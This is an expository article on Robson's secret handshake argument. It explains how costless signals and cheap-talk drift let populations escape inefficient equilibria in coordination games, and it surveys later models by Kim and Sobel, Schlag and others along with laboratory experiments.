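# The secret handshake argument in evolutionary game theory and its extension to games with private types

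## Inferior equilibria and evolutionary stability

The secret handshake is an argument in evolutionary game theory, which studies which behaviours spread through a large population whose members keep meeting. It concerns populations that have settled on a poor convention, where everyone would do better if everyone switched but nobody gains by switching alone. Arthur Robson argued in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) that a few newcomers can overturn such a convention if they recognise one another by a costless signal. Later researchers have studied when the argument holds and how it changes when players' preferences are private.

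### The GOOD/BAD game

A two-player game specifies each player's strategies and the payoff each receives for every pair of strategies. A small example from Kim and Sobel's *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (1995) shows the difficulty that Robson addressed. Two players choose simultaneously between GOOD and BAD. They receive 2 each if both choose GOOD, 1 each if both choose BAD, and nothing if their choices differ.

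| | Other plays GOOD | Other plays BAD |
|---|---|---|
| **You play GOOD** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **You play BAD** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each cell your payoff comes first.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. Both playing GOOD is a Nash equilibrium. Both playing BAD is one too, because a player who switches to GOOD alone gets 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses GOOD with probability 1/3 and BAD with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, GOOD has an expected payoff of 2 × 1/3 and BAD has an expected payoff of 1 × 2/3, so the two choices do equally well and each player averages only 2/3.

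One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Both playing GOOD Pareto-dominates both playing BAD, and the players in this game have no conflict of interest. An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome Pareto-dominates it.

Sensible players may still choose BAD, because a player who expects others to play BAD does best by playing it too, and the expectation then proves correct. Stricter definitions of rationality do little to rule this out. Game theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium to discard unreasonable equilibria, but Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that the bad equilibrium in a game of this kind passes the usual ones.

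### From players to populations

Players need not reason their way to an equilibrium. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes two interpretations of equilibrium that Nash gave in his 1950 doctoral thesis. In the first, rational players know the whole game and work out what to do. In the second, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, there is a large population for each position in the game, from which participants are drawn at random each time. These participants may know little about the game and may not be inclined to reason about it, but they learn from experience which strategies do well. If they end up using only strategies that do best against the current average behaviour, that average behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

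Nash never published the mass-action interpretation outside his thesis. Biologists came to the same view independently, after John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to animal conflict in 1973. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know how their work related to Nash's.

In the biological version, payoffs measure expected numbers of surviving offspring, and offspring inherit their parents' strategies. *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?* (Schlag 1994) describes a social version in which each agent observes one other member of their population. Agents copy only someone who earned more, and they are more likely to do so when the difference is larger. In a large population, both versions lead to the replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to its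 payoff minus the population average.

For the GOOD/BAD game the equation is short. Let p be the share of the population that plays GOOD, with everyone meeting at random. A GOOD player earns 2p on average and a BAD player earns 1 − p, and p changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(3p − 1).

This is negative when p is between 0 and 1/3 and positive when p is between 1/3 and 1. GOOD therefore dies out from any starting share below 1/3 and takes over from any share above it.

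The rate is also zero at p = 0, but this alone is weak evidence of stability. When people only imitate, nobody can switch to GOOD unless someone already plays it, however high its payoff would be. To test stability, we have to add a few GOOD players and see whether their share grows.

### Evolutionary stability

Maynard Smith and Price built that test into a definition. Suppose that a large population of incumbents all use strategy x, and that entrants who use some other strategy y make up a small share e. Each player's opponent is then an entrant with probability e and an incumbent with probability 1 − e. Writing u(x, y) for the payoff to x against y,

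- incumbents earn (1 − e)u(x, x) + e·u(x, y);
- entrants earn (1 − e)u(y, x) + e·u(y, y).

Strategy x is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative y the incumbents earn strictly more than the entrants whenever e is small enough. When e is tiny nearly all meetings are with incumbents, so the terms multiplied by 1 − e settle the comparison unless they are equal. That gives an equivalent definition in two conditions, which must hold for every y other than x:

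1. u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x). No strategy does better against the incumbents than they do against one another.
2. If u(x, x) = u(y, x), then u(x, y) > u(y, y). Where entrants tie against incumbents, the incumbents do better against entrants than entrants do against one another.

Condition 1 requires x to be in Nash equilibrium with itself. Condition 2 deals with ties, and the randomised equilibrium of the GOOD/BAD game shows why it is needed. Suppose all incumbents play GOOD with probability 1/3, and a few entrants always play GOOD. Against incumbents, entrants average 2/3, the same as incumbents do. But against entrants, an entrant earns 2 while an incumbent averages 2/3. The entrants therefore earn more on average and spread, so the randomised equilibrium is not an ESS.

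In a population where everyone plays BAD, incumbents earn 1 against one another, and a GOOD player earns 0 against them. Condition 1 holds strictly, so condition 2 is not needed and all-BAD is an ESS.

Only a large group of entrants can move the population out of the inferior equilibrium. Suppose a share e of the population plays GOOD. These entrants earn 2 when they meet each other and nothing otherwise, so they average 2e. Incumbents earn 1 when they meet each other and nothing otherwise, so they average 1 − e. If entrants are 1 per cent of the population, they average 0.02 and incumbents average 0.99. At 30 per cent, entrants still earn less, 0.6 against 0.7. They do better only when 2e exceeds 1 − e, which requires e to exceed one third. Entrants who play GOOD only some of the time need a larger share still. In a town of 1,000 people, more than 330 would have to change their habits at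 about the same time, and anyone who changed early would earn less than those who had not.

Weibull calls this threshold an invasion barrier and shows that every ESS (in a game with finitely many strategies) has one that holds against all entrants. Its height depends on the payoffs. All-GOOD is also an ESS, and BAD players would need more than two thirds of the population to displace it. The barrier around an inferior equilibrium can be much higher than one third. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, discuss two hunters who get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. When a share e of the population hunts stag and the rest hunt rabbits, stag hunters earn 9e on average and rabbit hunters earn 7 + e, so stag hunters do better only when e exceeds seven eighths.

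Evolutionary stability therefore does not imply efficiency, even when the efficient outcome is itself an equilibrium. Selection in these models depends on how individuals fare in the current population, not on whether a different population would fare better.

### Ties, neutral stability and stable sets

Ties between strategies turn out to matter a good deal once players can communicate, and two weaker notions of stability handle them.

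A neutrally stable strategy, or NSS, satisfies the same two conditions as an ESS, except that the strict inequality in condition 2 becomes weak. Rare entrants may do as well as the incumbents but never better. For example, in rock-scissors-paper, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a player who throws each sign a third of the time averages zero against every opponent. An entrant who always throws rock also averages zero against such players, and gets zero against another rock-thrower. Entrants can therefore match the even mixture but not beat it, so it is neutrally stable but not an ESS.

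A strategy is in strict Nash equilibrium with itself if it is the only best reply to itself, as BAD and GOOD both are. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, state that every such strategy is an ESS, every ESS is an NSS, and every NSS is in Nash equilibrium with itself, but that the converses are false.

Sometimes a group of strategies is stable as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a game with four strategies, two of which earn 1 against any opponent while the other two earn 1/2. Neither of the better strategies is an ESS, because they tie with each other and their shares of the population can drift freely. But entrants who use either of the worse strategies always decline as a share of the population. An evolutionarily stable set captures this kind of stability. Schlag's test requires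 one of the following to be true for every strategy p in the set and every possible entrant strategy q:

- q earns less against p than p earns against itself.
- q ties with p in that comparison, but earns less against itself than p earns against it.
- q ties with p in both comparisons, and q already belongs to the set.

In other words, only members of the set can match its members in every payoff comparison. An ESS is an evolutionarily stable set with a single member.

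### Cheap talk

We might expect people stuck with a bad convention to talk about it. Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that players exchange before a game and that do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Such a message matters only if it changes what somebody does next. In the standard model, both players simultaneously send a message from the same finite list, see each other's message, and then play the game. A strategy consists of a message to send and a rule that selects an action for each message the other player might send. With two messages and the actions GOOD and BAD, there are eight strategies, because each of the two messages can be combined with any of four rules.

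Cheap talk by itself never removes an equilibrium. Suppose that everyone plays BAD whatever anyone says. A player who announces GOOD will still face an opponent who plays BAD, so BAD is still a best reply. Because messages are ignored, players may as well send them at random, which gives nobody a reason to start listening. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium of this kind, and the GOOD/BAD game has one that gives each player a payoff of 1.

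Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but find the conclusion absurd. In one of their examples, two colleagues want to dine together, and both would prefer any of three good restaurants to the diner at the railway station. Babbling is an equilibrium there too, but in practice one of them names a good restaurant and they both go. Farrell and Rabin's explanation of why the listener should believe the announcement also applies to the GOOD/BAD game. If the other player believes "I will play GOOD", the speaker wants to play GOOD. A speaker who meant to play BAD would not want the other player to believe it, because the two would then fail to match. The listener should therefore believe the message, provided that both players already understand the words.

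That proviso makes two strong assumptions, that players share a language from outside the model and that they habitually take words at their usual meaning. Kim and Sobel and others in the evolutionary literature assume neither. They treat messages as arbitrary marks and ask whether selection alone can give the marks a use that leads the population to GOOD.

Messages may allow a population to escape the all-BAD equilibrium. Without messages, anyone who departs from all-BAD gets a lower payoff. Once messages are available, players can depart from the common strategy without lowering their payoff, for instance by sending a different word while still playing BAD, or by planning a different response to a word that nobody uses. All-BAD is still an equilibrium but no longer a strict one, and Robson's handshake relies on the resulting ties in payoffs.

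### Players who know only their own preferences

So far both players have known everything about the game, including each other's preferences, but often they do not. Suppose two pedestrians approach each other on a narrow path. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they bump. Each has a preferred side, known only to that pedestrian, which is the pedestrian's type. Passing on the preferred side is worth 2, passing on the other side is worth 1 and a bump is worth 0. Each pedestrian thinks the other equally likely to prefer either side. A strategy now specifies an action for each possible type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's action is a best reply given the probabilities of the other player's types and what each of those types would do. "Everyone keeps left" is such an equilibrium, since a pedestrian who prefers the right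 gets 1 by keeping left and 0 by keeping right. "Everyone keeps right" is an equilibrium for the same reason. "Each keeps to the preferred side" is also an equilibrium. The other pedestrian then goes each way half the time, so following one's preference yields 1 on average and going against it yields 1/2. If everyone keeps left instead, those who prefer the left get 2 and those who prefer the right still get 1, so nobody does worse than when all follow their own preference. Keeping left and keeping right are equally good ex ante, before pedestrians learn their types, since each rule gives an expected payoff of 1.5. At the interim stage, when pedestrians know their own types, each rule is better for one type and worse for the other.

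## How Robson's secret handshake works

Players who switch to GOOD in an all-BAD population do badly because nearly everyone they meet plays BAD. Robson's entrants avoid this loss by playing GOOD only with each other. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* gives them a costless signal, and they play GOOD with anyone who sends it and BAD with everyone else. Incumbents play BAD with everyone.

### The payoff calculation

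Let entrants make up a share e of a large population that plays the GOOD/BAD game. When an entrant meets an incumbent, both play BAD and get 1 each. When two entrants meet, both play GOOD and get 2 each. An entrant therefore earns on average

(1 − e) × 1 + e × 2 = 1 + e.

An incumbent gets 1 from every meeting, so entrants are ahead by e, however small e is. The table compares these entrants with ones who have no signal and simply play GOOD.

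| Entrants' share | GOOD players without a signal | Incumbents facing them | Handshake entrants | Incumbents facing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1 |

Entrants without a signal face the one-third threshold because they give up a payoff of 1 whenever they meet an incumbent. Handshake entrants give up nothing in these meetings, so they face no threshold. The handshake also removes the seven-eighths threshold in the stag hunt, because entrants who hunt rabbits with incumbents and stag with each other earn 7 + 2e, against 7 for the incumbents.

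All-BAD now fails the second condition for an ESS. Handshake entrants earn 1 against incumbents, the same as incumbents earn against one another, so condition 1 holds only as a tie. Condition 2 then fails because incumbents earn 1 against entrants, while entrants earn 2 against each other. This means all-BAD is not even neutrally stable. Kim and Sobel describe Robson's method as creating extra strategies, and the handshake strategy that defeats all-BAD is one of them.

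The entrants' advantage is tiny at first because rare entrants seldom meet each other. In the replicator dynamics their share e changes at the rate e²(1 − e), which is positive for every share between 0 and 1 but very small when e is small. If time is measured so that a strategy earning 1 more than the population average grows at a rate of 100 per cent per unit, entrants who start at 1 per cent need about 103 units to reach half the population. Getting from 1 to 2 per cent takes about half of that time. They need fewer than 6 more units to get from half to 99 per cent. If they start at 0.1 per cent, they need about 1,000 units to reach half.

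In a finite population, a lone entrant never meets another entrant, so it earns the same payoff as the incumbents. The signal gives an advantage only when at least two entrants are present, and chance could easily eliminate so small a group before it grew.

### The general claim

Robson states the result for any evolutionary game that has several ESSs with different payoffs. A suitable entrant will "destroy" any ESS that pays less than another. To see why, let x be the inferior ESS and z the superior one, so that u(z, z) is greater than u(x, x). Entrants play x against anyone without the signal and z against anyone with it. They earn

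(1 − e)u(x, x) + e·u(z, z),

while incumbents earn u(x, x) whoever they meet. The difference is e[u(z, z) − u(x, x)], which is positive at every share. The payoffs from a meeting between x and z do not appear, because the entrants' rule prevents such meetings. Those are the payoffs that can make the barrier so high for entrants without a signal.

Entrants can use the handshake to invade a population that plays BAD, but not one that plays GOOD. Suppose that everyone plays GOOD and a small share e of entrants use a signal to play BAD among themselves. The entrants earn 2 from incumbents and 1 from each other, which averages 2 − e. Incumbents earn 2, so the entrants die out.

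According to Schlag's *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics* (1993), Robson's formal result is narrower than his general statement. It concerns two-action games in which both players get the same positive payoff if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. In these games, only the efficient strategy resists handshake entrants. Schlag also points out that Robson considers only entrants who play a pure strategy different from the population's, and so does not prove that the efficient ESS is stable against every possible entrant. Entrants who carry a new signal and play GOOD with everyone do exactly as well as a population that already plays GOOD, so selection does not remove them. Schlag notes that without a further assumption, such as a cost of entry, an unlimited number of types can build up.

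These gaps concern what happens at the efficient outcome. The argument against the inferior outcome still holds, because a single successful entrant is enough to show that an equilibrium is not an ESS.

### Why the handshake has to be secret

The calculation assumes that incumbents treat entrants as they treat everyone else. In Robson's model, entrants recognise others who entered at the same time, but the rest of the population, as Schlag explains, can tell them apart only by the strategies they play. An entrant plays BAD with an incumbent, as another incumbent would, so the incumbent can't distinguish between them and treats both the same way.

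Suppose instead that incumbents could see the signal and responded to it by playing GOOD with probability 1/3 and BAD with probability 2/3. When an entrant met an incumbent, each would then get 2/3 on average, whichever action the entrant chose. Entrants would earn 2/3 + 4e/3 overall and incumbents 1 − e/3, so entrants would again face a barrier, doing better only if they made up more than a fifth of the population. Incumbents would lose nothing by being disposed to respond this way as long as nobody gave the signal, so selection would not have removed the disposition beforehand. In Schlag's account, entrants with a visible signal can take over only if the original population does not punish them for using it, and much of the later work on cheap talk is about whether it would.

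The argument has other requirements, and small changes to the calculation show how much each one matters.

- **The signal costs nothing.** If it cost c at every meeting, entrants would earn 1 + e − c and would gain only when their share exceeded c. A cost of 0.05 would create a barrier of 5 per cent.
- **Incumbents do not already carry it.** If 1 per cent of incumbents happened to have the same mark, entrants would waste GOOD on them. Entrants would then gain only once their own share passed about 1 per cent.
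- **Entrants act on it.** Someone who carries the signal but plays BAD with everyone has no advantage over the incumbents, and someone who carries it but plays GOOD with everyone faces the old one-third threshold.

Robson's model also needs a new signal for each new group of entrants. Schlag points out that the inefficient equilibria found in models with a fixed list of messages would not survive if every entrant could bring a new message. But Schlag argues that in some games, an endless supply of signals would let new types keep entering, and their number would go to infinity. In one such game, two players get 2 each if they choose different actions, 1 each if both choose the first action and nothing if both choose the second. Two players of the same type have no way to settle who takes which action, so every type does better against a different type than against its own.

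### Coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

Robson illustrates the argument with "the simplest possible example", a coordination game. The better outcome lasts in such a game because entrants have no reason to cheat each other. A player who gives the signal and then plays BAD with everyone gets 1 from incumbents and nothing from entrants. This averages 1 − e, which is less than either group earns.

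Robson's second application, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, lacks this safeguard. Suppose the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so all-defect is the only ESS and the general claim does not apply. Entrants with a secret handshake can still invade, because they cooperate with signallers and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 + e, as in the GOOD/BAD game, while incumbents earn 1. But a player who gives the signal and then defects earns 1 + 2e, so Robson concludes that the superior outcome "may be temporarily but not permanently attained".

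The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* cite Robson on a similar difficulty in theories of how preferences evolve. Some of these theories say that preferences against a person's material interest work as commitments, which benefit that person because other people can see them. But a mimic who showed the same outward signs and had ordinary selfish preferences would do even better.

The third application is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play repeatedly and can respond to each other's past moves. Suppose each round has a 9/10 chance of being followed by another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. A strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over a match, two players who always defect get 10 each on average, and two who use tit for tat get 20 each. A player who always defects against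 tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 12 on average, while the tit-for-tat player gets 9 on average.

In this repeated game, handshake entrants can always defect against players without the signal and play tit for tat with those who have it. They earn 10 + 10e, while the incumbents earn 10. A player who gives the signal and then always defects earns only 10 + 2e, because the other player stops cooperating after the first round. Repetition removes the gain from cheating that undid cooperation in the one-shot game. Robson writes that the argument "seems to render the 'evolution of co-operation' ultimately inevitable".

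This conclusion is less secure than the one for coordination games. If always defecting and tit for tat are the only strategies in the repeated game, both are ESSs and the general claim applies directly. With more strategies available, tit for tat is only neutrally stable. Players who cooperate unconditionally do as well as tit for tat players in a population of the two, so their share can drift upwards. Once they make up more than four ninths of the population, a few players who always defect can earn more than everyone else. The handshake explains how a population could leave universal defection, but it does not by itself guarantee that cooperation lasts.

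### Green beards

Biologists already knew a similar idea when *Efficiency in evolutionary games* circulated as a University of Michigan working paper in 1989. In 1964 William Hamilton, who explained why animals help their relatives, also considered a gene, or a group of closely linked genes, that gave its carriers a visible trait, enabled them to recognise the trait in others and made them help those who had it. Such a gene could spread because the help would go to other carriers, even those that were not close relatives. The idea became known as the green-beard effect after Richard Dawkins, in 1976, imagined a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them generous to anyone else with one. Dawkins thought this possible but unlikely, since a single gene would have to produce both the beard and the generosity. A carrier that had the beard but helped no one would also do better than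 those that helped.

Robson's entrants likewise carry a mark, recognise it in others and treat those others differently. But the green beard was meant to explain altruism, where the gene spreads because other carriers gain more than the helper loses. The handshake in a coordination game involves no sacrifice, because GOOD is the best reply to GOOD. A player who carries the mark but doesn't play GOOD therefore does worse than those who do, although the same kind of cheat would prosper among altruists.

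Robson's entrants also need a rule for dealing with players who lack the mark. A green-bearded altruist can withhold help from them, but entrants in a coordination game have to match what the incumbents do, even when they have a better convention among themselves. With this rule, Robson could use recognition to explain a change of convention. He could also argue that an equilibrium that resists every small group of ordinary entrants can still give way to a small group whose members recognize one another.

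## How costless messages move a population to the better equilibrium

In Robson's model, only the entrants can detect their signal, but everyone can hear an ordinary message. Each incumbent's strategy already specifies a response to any new message, so how well entrants do with one depends on that response.

Suppose players of the GOOD/BAD game can send one of two messages, red or blue, and everyone sends red and plays BAD. Some incumbents would respond to blue by playing BAD and others by playing GOOD. Because nobody sends blue, both kinds earn 1 at every meeting, so selection favors neither and their shares of the population can drift.

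### Recognition and drift

The handshake still works if incumbents would answer blue with BAD. Entrants use blue as their signal and earn 1 + e, as in Robson's model. This is the recognition route, in which the message lets entrants separate themselves from incumbents. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games* (Amaya 2004) gives it as the usual argument in the literature.

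On the drift route, the incumbents change first. If enough of them come to answer blue with GOOD, one person can gain by sending blue and playing GOOD. This person doesn't need a second entrant or any way of recognising one, and earns 2 at every meeting if all incumbents would answer blue with GOOD.

Each route requires entrants to treat incumbents in a different way. The table shows what an entrant earns when entrants are so rare that they meet only incumbents. Incumbents earn 1 when they meet each other.

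| Incumbents who would answer blue with GOOD | Entrant sends blue, plays BAD with red senders | Entrant sends blue, plays GOOD with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.50 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| All | 0 | 2 |

Recognition works in the top row, where entrants earn the same payoff as incumbents at first and a higher one once they start to meet one another. The drift route works when more than half of the incumbents would answer blue with GOOD. If only a quarter would, a rare entrant of either kind loses. But while nobody sends blue, nothing prevents the share of incumbents who would answer it with GOOD from drifting above half.

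Schlag reports that Karl Wärneryd proved an early result in 1991 for symmetric two-action games in which players earn something only by matching. In these games, a pure strategy is neutrally stable if and only if it earns the highest payoff. The result combines the cases at the two ends of the table, because when everyone uses the same pure strategy, all incumbents give the same answer to an unused message. If incumbents who play BAD with each other also answer the message with BAD, mutants can use it to recognize each other and play GOOD together. If they answer with GOOD, even a lone deviator can earn more by sending the message and playing GOOD. The result does not extend to mixed strategies, among which Schlag found an inefficient ESS.

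Both routes also assume that players can change their messages and actions equally easily. Amaya considers firms that can change their messages at any time but can only occasionally acquire the equipment for a different project. Incumbents with equipment only for the inferior project can then copy the entrants' message, and they will if it raises their payoff. In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, a rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other player hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts rabbits, so rabbit hunters copy the message and the handshake fails. If the 8 were a 6, they would have no reason to copy it. Amaya shows that the inefficient equilibrium is stable in the first case and unstable in the second. The GOOD/BAD game is like the second case because a BAD player gets nothing from a partner who plays GOOD.

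### Kim and Sobel's model

Kim and Sobel made the drift route into a model with explicit rules for who changes strategy and what they can change to. A finite population has two groups of equal size, one for each role in the game. In every round, each person plays once against everyone in the other group. One person may then change strategy, under four assumptions:

1. Only one person changes at a time.
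2. Someone who earned the least in their role has some chance of being that person.
3. The person may adopt any strategy that would have earned at least as much against the current population. Each such strategy has some chance of adoption, even if nobody uses it yet.
4. Nobody adopts a strategy that would have earned less.

The result depends mainly on the third assumption. It allows people to try strategies absent from the population, which pure imitation would never produce, and it allows the drift, which consists of changes that don't affect payoffs.

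Suppose there are ten people in each role, and all twenty send red and play BAD whatever they hear. Everyone earns 10 a round. A person in role two switches to a rule of playing GOOD on hearing blue. Nobody sends blue, so this person still earns 10 and selection does not act against the change. Others in role two may make the same switch, one at a time. A person in role one who sends blue and plays GOOD earns 12 once six have switched, and 20 once all ten have. The rest of role one can then follow, each raising the payoff of everybody in role two by 1, until all twenty people earn 20.

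The population can't go back the same way. Suppose that everyone now sends blue and plays GOOD, and that someone in role two drifts to answering red with BAD. A person in role one who switched to red would lose 2 when meeting that player, so the fourth assumption rules out the switch. The first assumption also matters, because if both people changed in the same round, each change would be harmless against the old population, but together they would produce a mismatch.

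Kim and Sobel prove that this happens in every common interest game with at least two messages. The stag hunt is a common interest game, like the GOOD/BAD game, because 9 each is better for both hunters than any other outcome. Kim and Sobel define a stable set as a smallest collection of population states that the process cannot leave once it has entered. A common interest game with messages has exactly one such set, made up of all the states in which everyone gets the efficient payoff. Payoffs reach that level with probability one from any starting point.

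The proof must also cover populations that already use every message. People in role one can switch, one after another, to the same best reply to role two's current behaviour. Role two does not change while they do this, so the strategy remains a best reply until the last person has switched. Everyone in role one then sends the same message, the other messages are unused, and drift can begin. Hurkens and Schlag (1999), in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*, point out that this step depends on having separate roles. In a single population, people who switch also meet one another, so each switch changes the payoffs the next person can expect.

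Kim and Sobel extend their result to a single population, but they need far more messages. Two per person are enough, or 2,000 for a population of 1,000. Kim and Sobel also have to assume that everyone, not only poor performers, has some chance to revise their strategy.

Convergence could be very slow. The path in the proof requires everyone in one group to change strategy while no one in the other group does. If each chance to revise is equally likely to go to either group, ten in a row go to role two about once in 1,000 tries. With 100 people in each role, a run of 100 happens about once in 10³⁰ tries. There may well be quicker paths, but Kim and Sobel do not identify any, and they accept that a population could remain at an inefficient outcome for a long time. Schlag raises the same concern about large populations, where the events that the proof relies on have a probability close to zero.

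### When interests conflict

In games without common interest, the same drift keeps the population from settling on any one outcome. Kim and Sobel show that there is still only one stable set, but it now includes, for every efficient payoff pair, a state in which every match yields that pair. The population therefore visits every efficient outcome infinitely often.

They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim gets 0. Everyone starts by sending red and defecting. Nobody sends blue, so people in role two can drift to answering blue with cooperation without lowering their payoff. People in role one then start to send blue while still defecting, which gives them 3 and leaves role two with 0. This outcome counts as efficient, because any other would leave role one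 worse off. It doesn't last, because people in role two go back to defecting as they get the chance to revise, and everyone gets 1 again. The process can then repeat, and the roles may be reversed.

The population can also pass through mutual cooperation. After role two has drifted, someone in role one might switch to sending blue and cooperating. This raises their payoff from 1 to 2, so the third assumption allows it, even though sending blue and defecting would give 3. The population could not take this path if people could switch only to best replies.

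Kim and Sobel conclude that their process gives little guidance about play in games without common interest. They cannot say how much time the population spends at each outcome without adding detail about how likely each change is. They attribute this to their third assumption, which lets a person plan to answer an unused message with an action that is never a good idea. They suggest that even people of limited rationality should be able to avoid some of these responses. In an earlier version of the paper, they used a stricter test due to Jeroen Swinkels, which admits only entrants whose strategies are best replies once they have entered.

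Conflicting interests are less of an obstacle when only one side can send messages. Suppose two people want to meet. If they meet at the café, the speaker gets 2 and the listener gets 1. If they meet at the park, these payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get nothing. When a message is unused, listeners can drift towards responding to it by going to the café. Speakers then send that message and go to the café themselves. Listeners keep going there because anyone who switched to the park would be alone. Kim and Sobel prove that only the speakers' favourite outcome survives, provided that speakers can get their highest payoff only in a strict equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition.

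### Related results

Several economists reached similar results about efficiency at around the same time, though differences between their models affect the conclusions. Matsui's *Cheap-talk and cooperation in a society* (1991) was the first paper to study cheap talk with an explicit account of how behaviour changes. Sobel published a separate result in 1993, and Schlag followed with a theorem about the replicator dynamics.

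| | Population | How behaviour changes | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsui | Infinite, two roles | Moves towards current best replies | Two actions, common interest |
| Wärneryd | One population | Static test against rare entrants | Two actions, payoffs only for matching |
| Sobel | Finite, two roles, pure strategies | Static test against replacements | Common interest |
| Kim and Sobel | Finite, two roles, pure strategies | One person at a time, ties allowed | Any finite two-player game |
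| Schlag | Infinite, two roles | Replicator dynamics with rare mutations | Any finite two-player game |

Matsui uses a stability concept from Gilboa and Matsui (1991), *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, in which the population's behaviour moves gradually towards best replies to current behaviour. A cyclically stable set is a collection of states that such movements cannot leave, and within which they can lead from any state to any other. With cheap talk, the efficient outcome is the only cyclically stable one in a two-action common interest game. The result extends to games with more actions if players earn something only by matching, but Kim and Sobel note that it does not hold for larger common interest games in general. The population may already be using every message, leaving none with which to propose something better.

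One of Kim and Sobel's examples, which Schlag also discusses, shows how this can happen. Each player has three actions. Of the nine combinations, one pays the first player 2 and the second 1, one pays them 1 and 2, one pays them 10 each, and the rest pay nothing. Half of each group sends red and half sends blue. Players choose the combination that favours the first player if their messages differ and the one that favours the second if they match, so everyone averages 1.5. Both messages are already used to choose between these two inefficient equilibria, which leaves no unused message for suggesting the outcome worth 10.

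Sobel's 1993 result covers common interest games in general. According to Kim and Sobel, it avoids this kind of problem by assuming a large supply of messages and a finite population in which everyone uses a pure strategy. Their later model needs only two messages, allows a wider range of replacements and describes the path of change explicitly. Sobel also applied the static test to infinitely repeated games and games with private information.

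In 1991, Matsui and Rafael Rob added occasional mistakes to a finite population, as did Georg Nöldeke, Larry Samuelson and Eric van Damme. Both teams found that in pure coordination games with messages, the population spends nearly all its time at efficient outcomes when mistakes are very rare. Mistakes can still move the population away from those outcomes, but Kim and Sobel's fourth assumption rules this out.

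#### Schlag's two-population theorem

Schlag examines which games have a stable outcome once players can talk. The model has two large populations, one for each role, which change by the replicator dynamics and receive rare mutations. Schlag shows that a finite game with a finite list of messages has an asymptotically stable set if and only if the game has common interest, meaning that whenever either player gets their highest possible payoff, the other does too. After a small disturbance, a population in an asymptotically stable set stays near where it was and eventually settles back into the set. In common interest games, this set consists of all the efficient states.

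Common interest is sufficient because a message can always fall out of use. What a strategy earns in one population depends only on behaviour in the other, so the dynamics preserve a kind of volume and cannot shrink a region of mixed states to a point. Schlag uses this to show that every minimal attracting set, meaning a smallest set that draws in the states around it, contains a state in which each population uses a single pure strategy. All but one of the messages are unused in that state, and drift can then lead to the better equilibrium. In the game with the outcome worth 10, first players do better when messages differ and second players do better when they match, so the shares of red and blue move in closed loops around the even split. Rare mutations can move the population from one loop to another until a message falls out of use.

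A simple game shows why common interest is also necessary. Players in role one have no choice and always get 1. Players in role two choose between L, which gives them 1, and R, which gives them 0. Without messages, everyone in role two ends up playing L. With messages, suppose everyone in role one sends red. Players in role two can drift to answering blue with R, since nobody sends blue. Players in role one can then drift to sending blue, since the message makes no difference to their payoff. Role two then gets 0 until players who answer blue with L take over. The population keeps leaving the outcome in which role two gets 1, because role one gets its highest payoff whatever role two does.

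The theorem depends on the choice of dynamics. Population geneticists often use a version of the replicator equation that divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff. Schlag notes that under this version the even mixture of red and blue becomes stable, so players can remain stuck with the two poor outcomes indefinitely. Common interest still guarantees that efficiency is stable, but not that it is the only stable result.

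### Messages in the laboratory

Experiments on cheap talk test something narrower than these theories. Subjects already share a language, and the experimenter usually gives them messages that refer to the actions, so a message such as "I intend to play Top" does not need drift to give it a use. Ellingsen and Östling (2009) similarly argue in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that evolutionary models can explain how a language emerges in games that people have played for a long time, but are less suited to explaining how people use an existing language in a new game.

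Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared play with no messages, a message from one player, and messages from both. Each player chose a safe or a risky action, and the pair reached the efficient equilibrium if both chose the risky one. Ellingsen and Östling report that pairs did so 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent with one-way messages and 91 per cent with two-way messages. Many players were still unwilling to take the risk after a single message, but hearing from both sides seems to have reassured them.

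Later experiments confirm that talk helps, but not that two-way talk is best. For *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) recruited 136 people online, about 20 for each version of the experiment. The participants played 15 rounds with new partners drawn at random and saw the result after each round. Agranov measured how often pairs reached the efficient outcome in the last five rounds.

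| Efficient play | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 20% | 90% | 51% |
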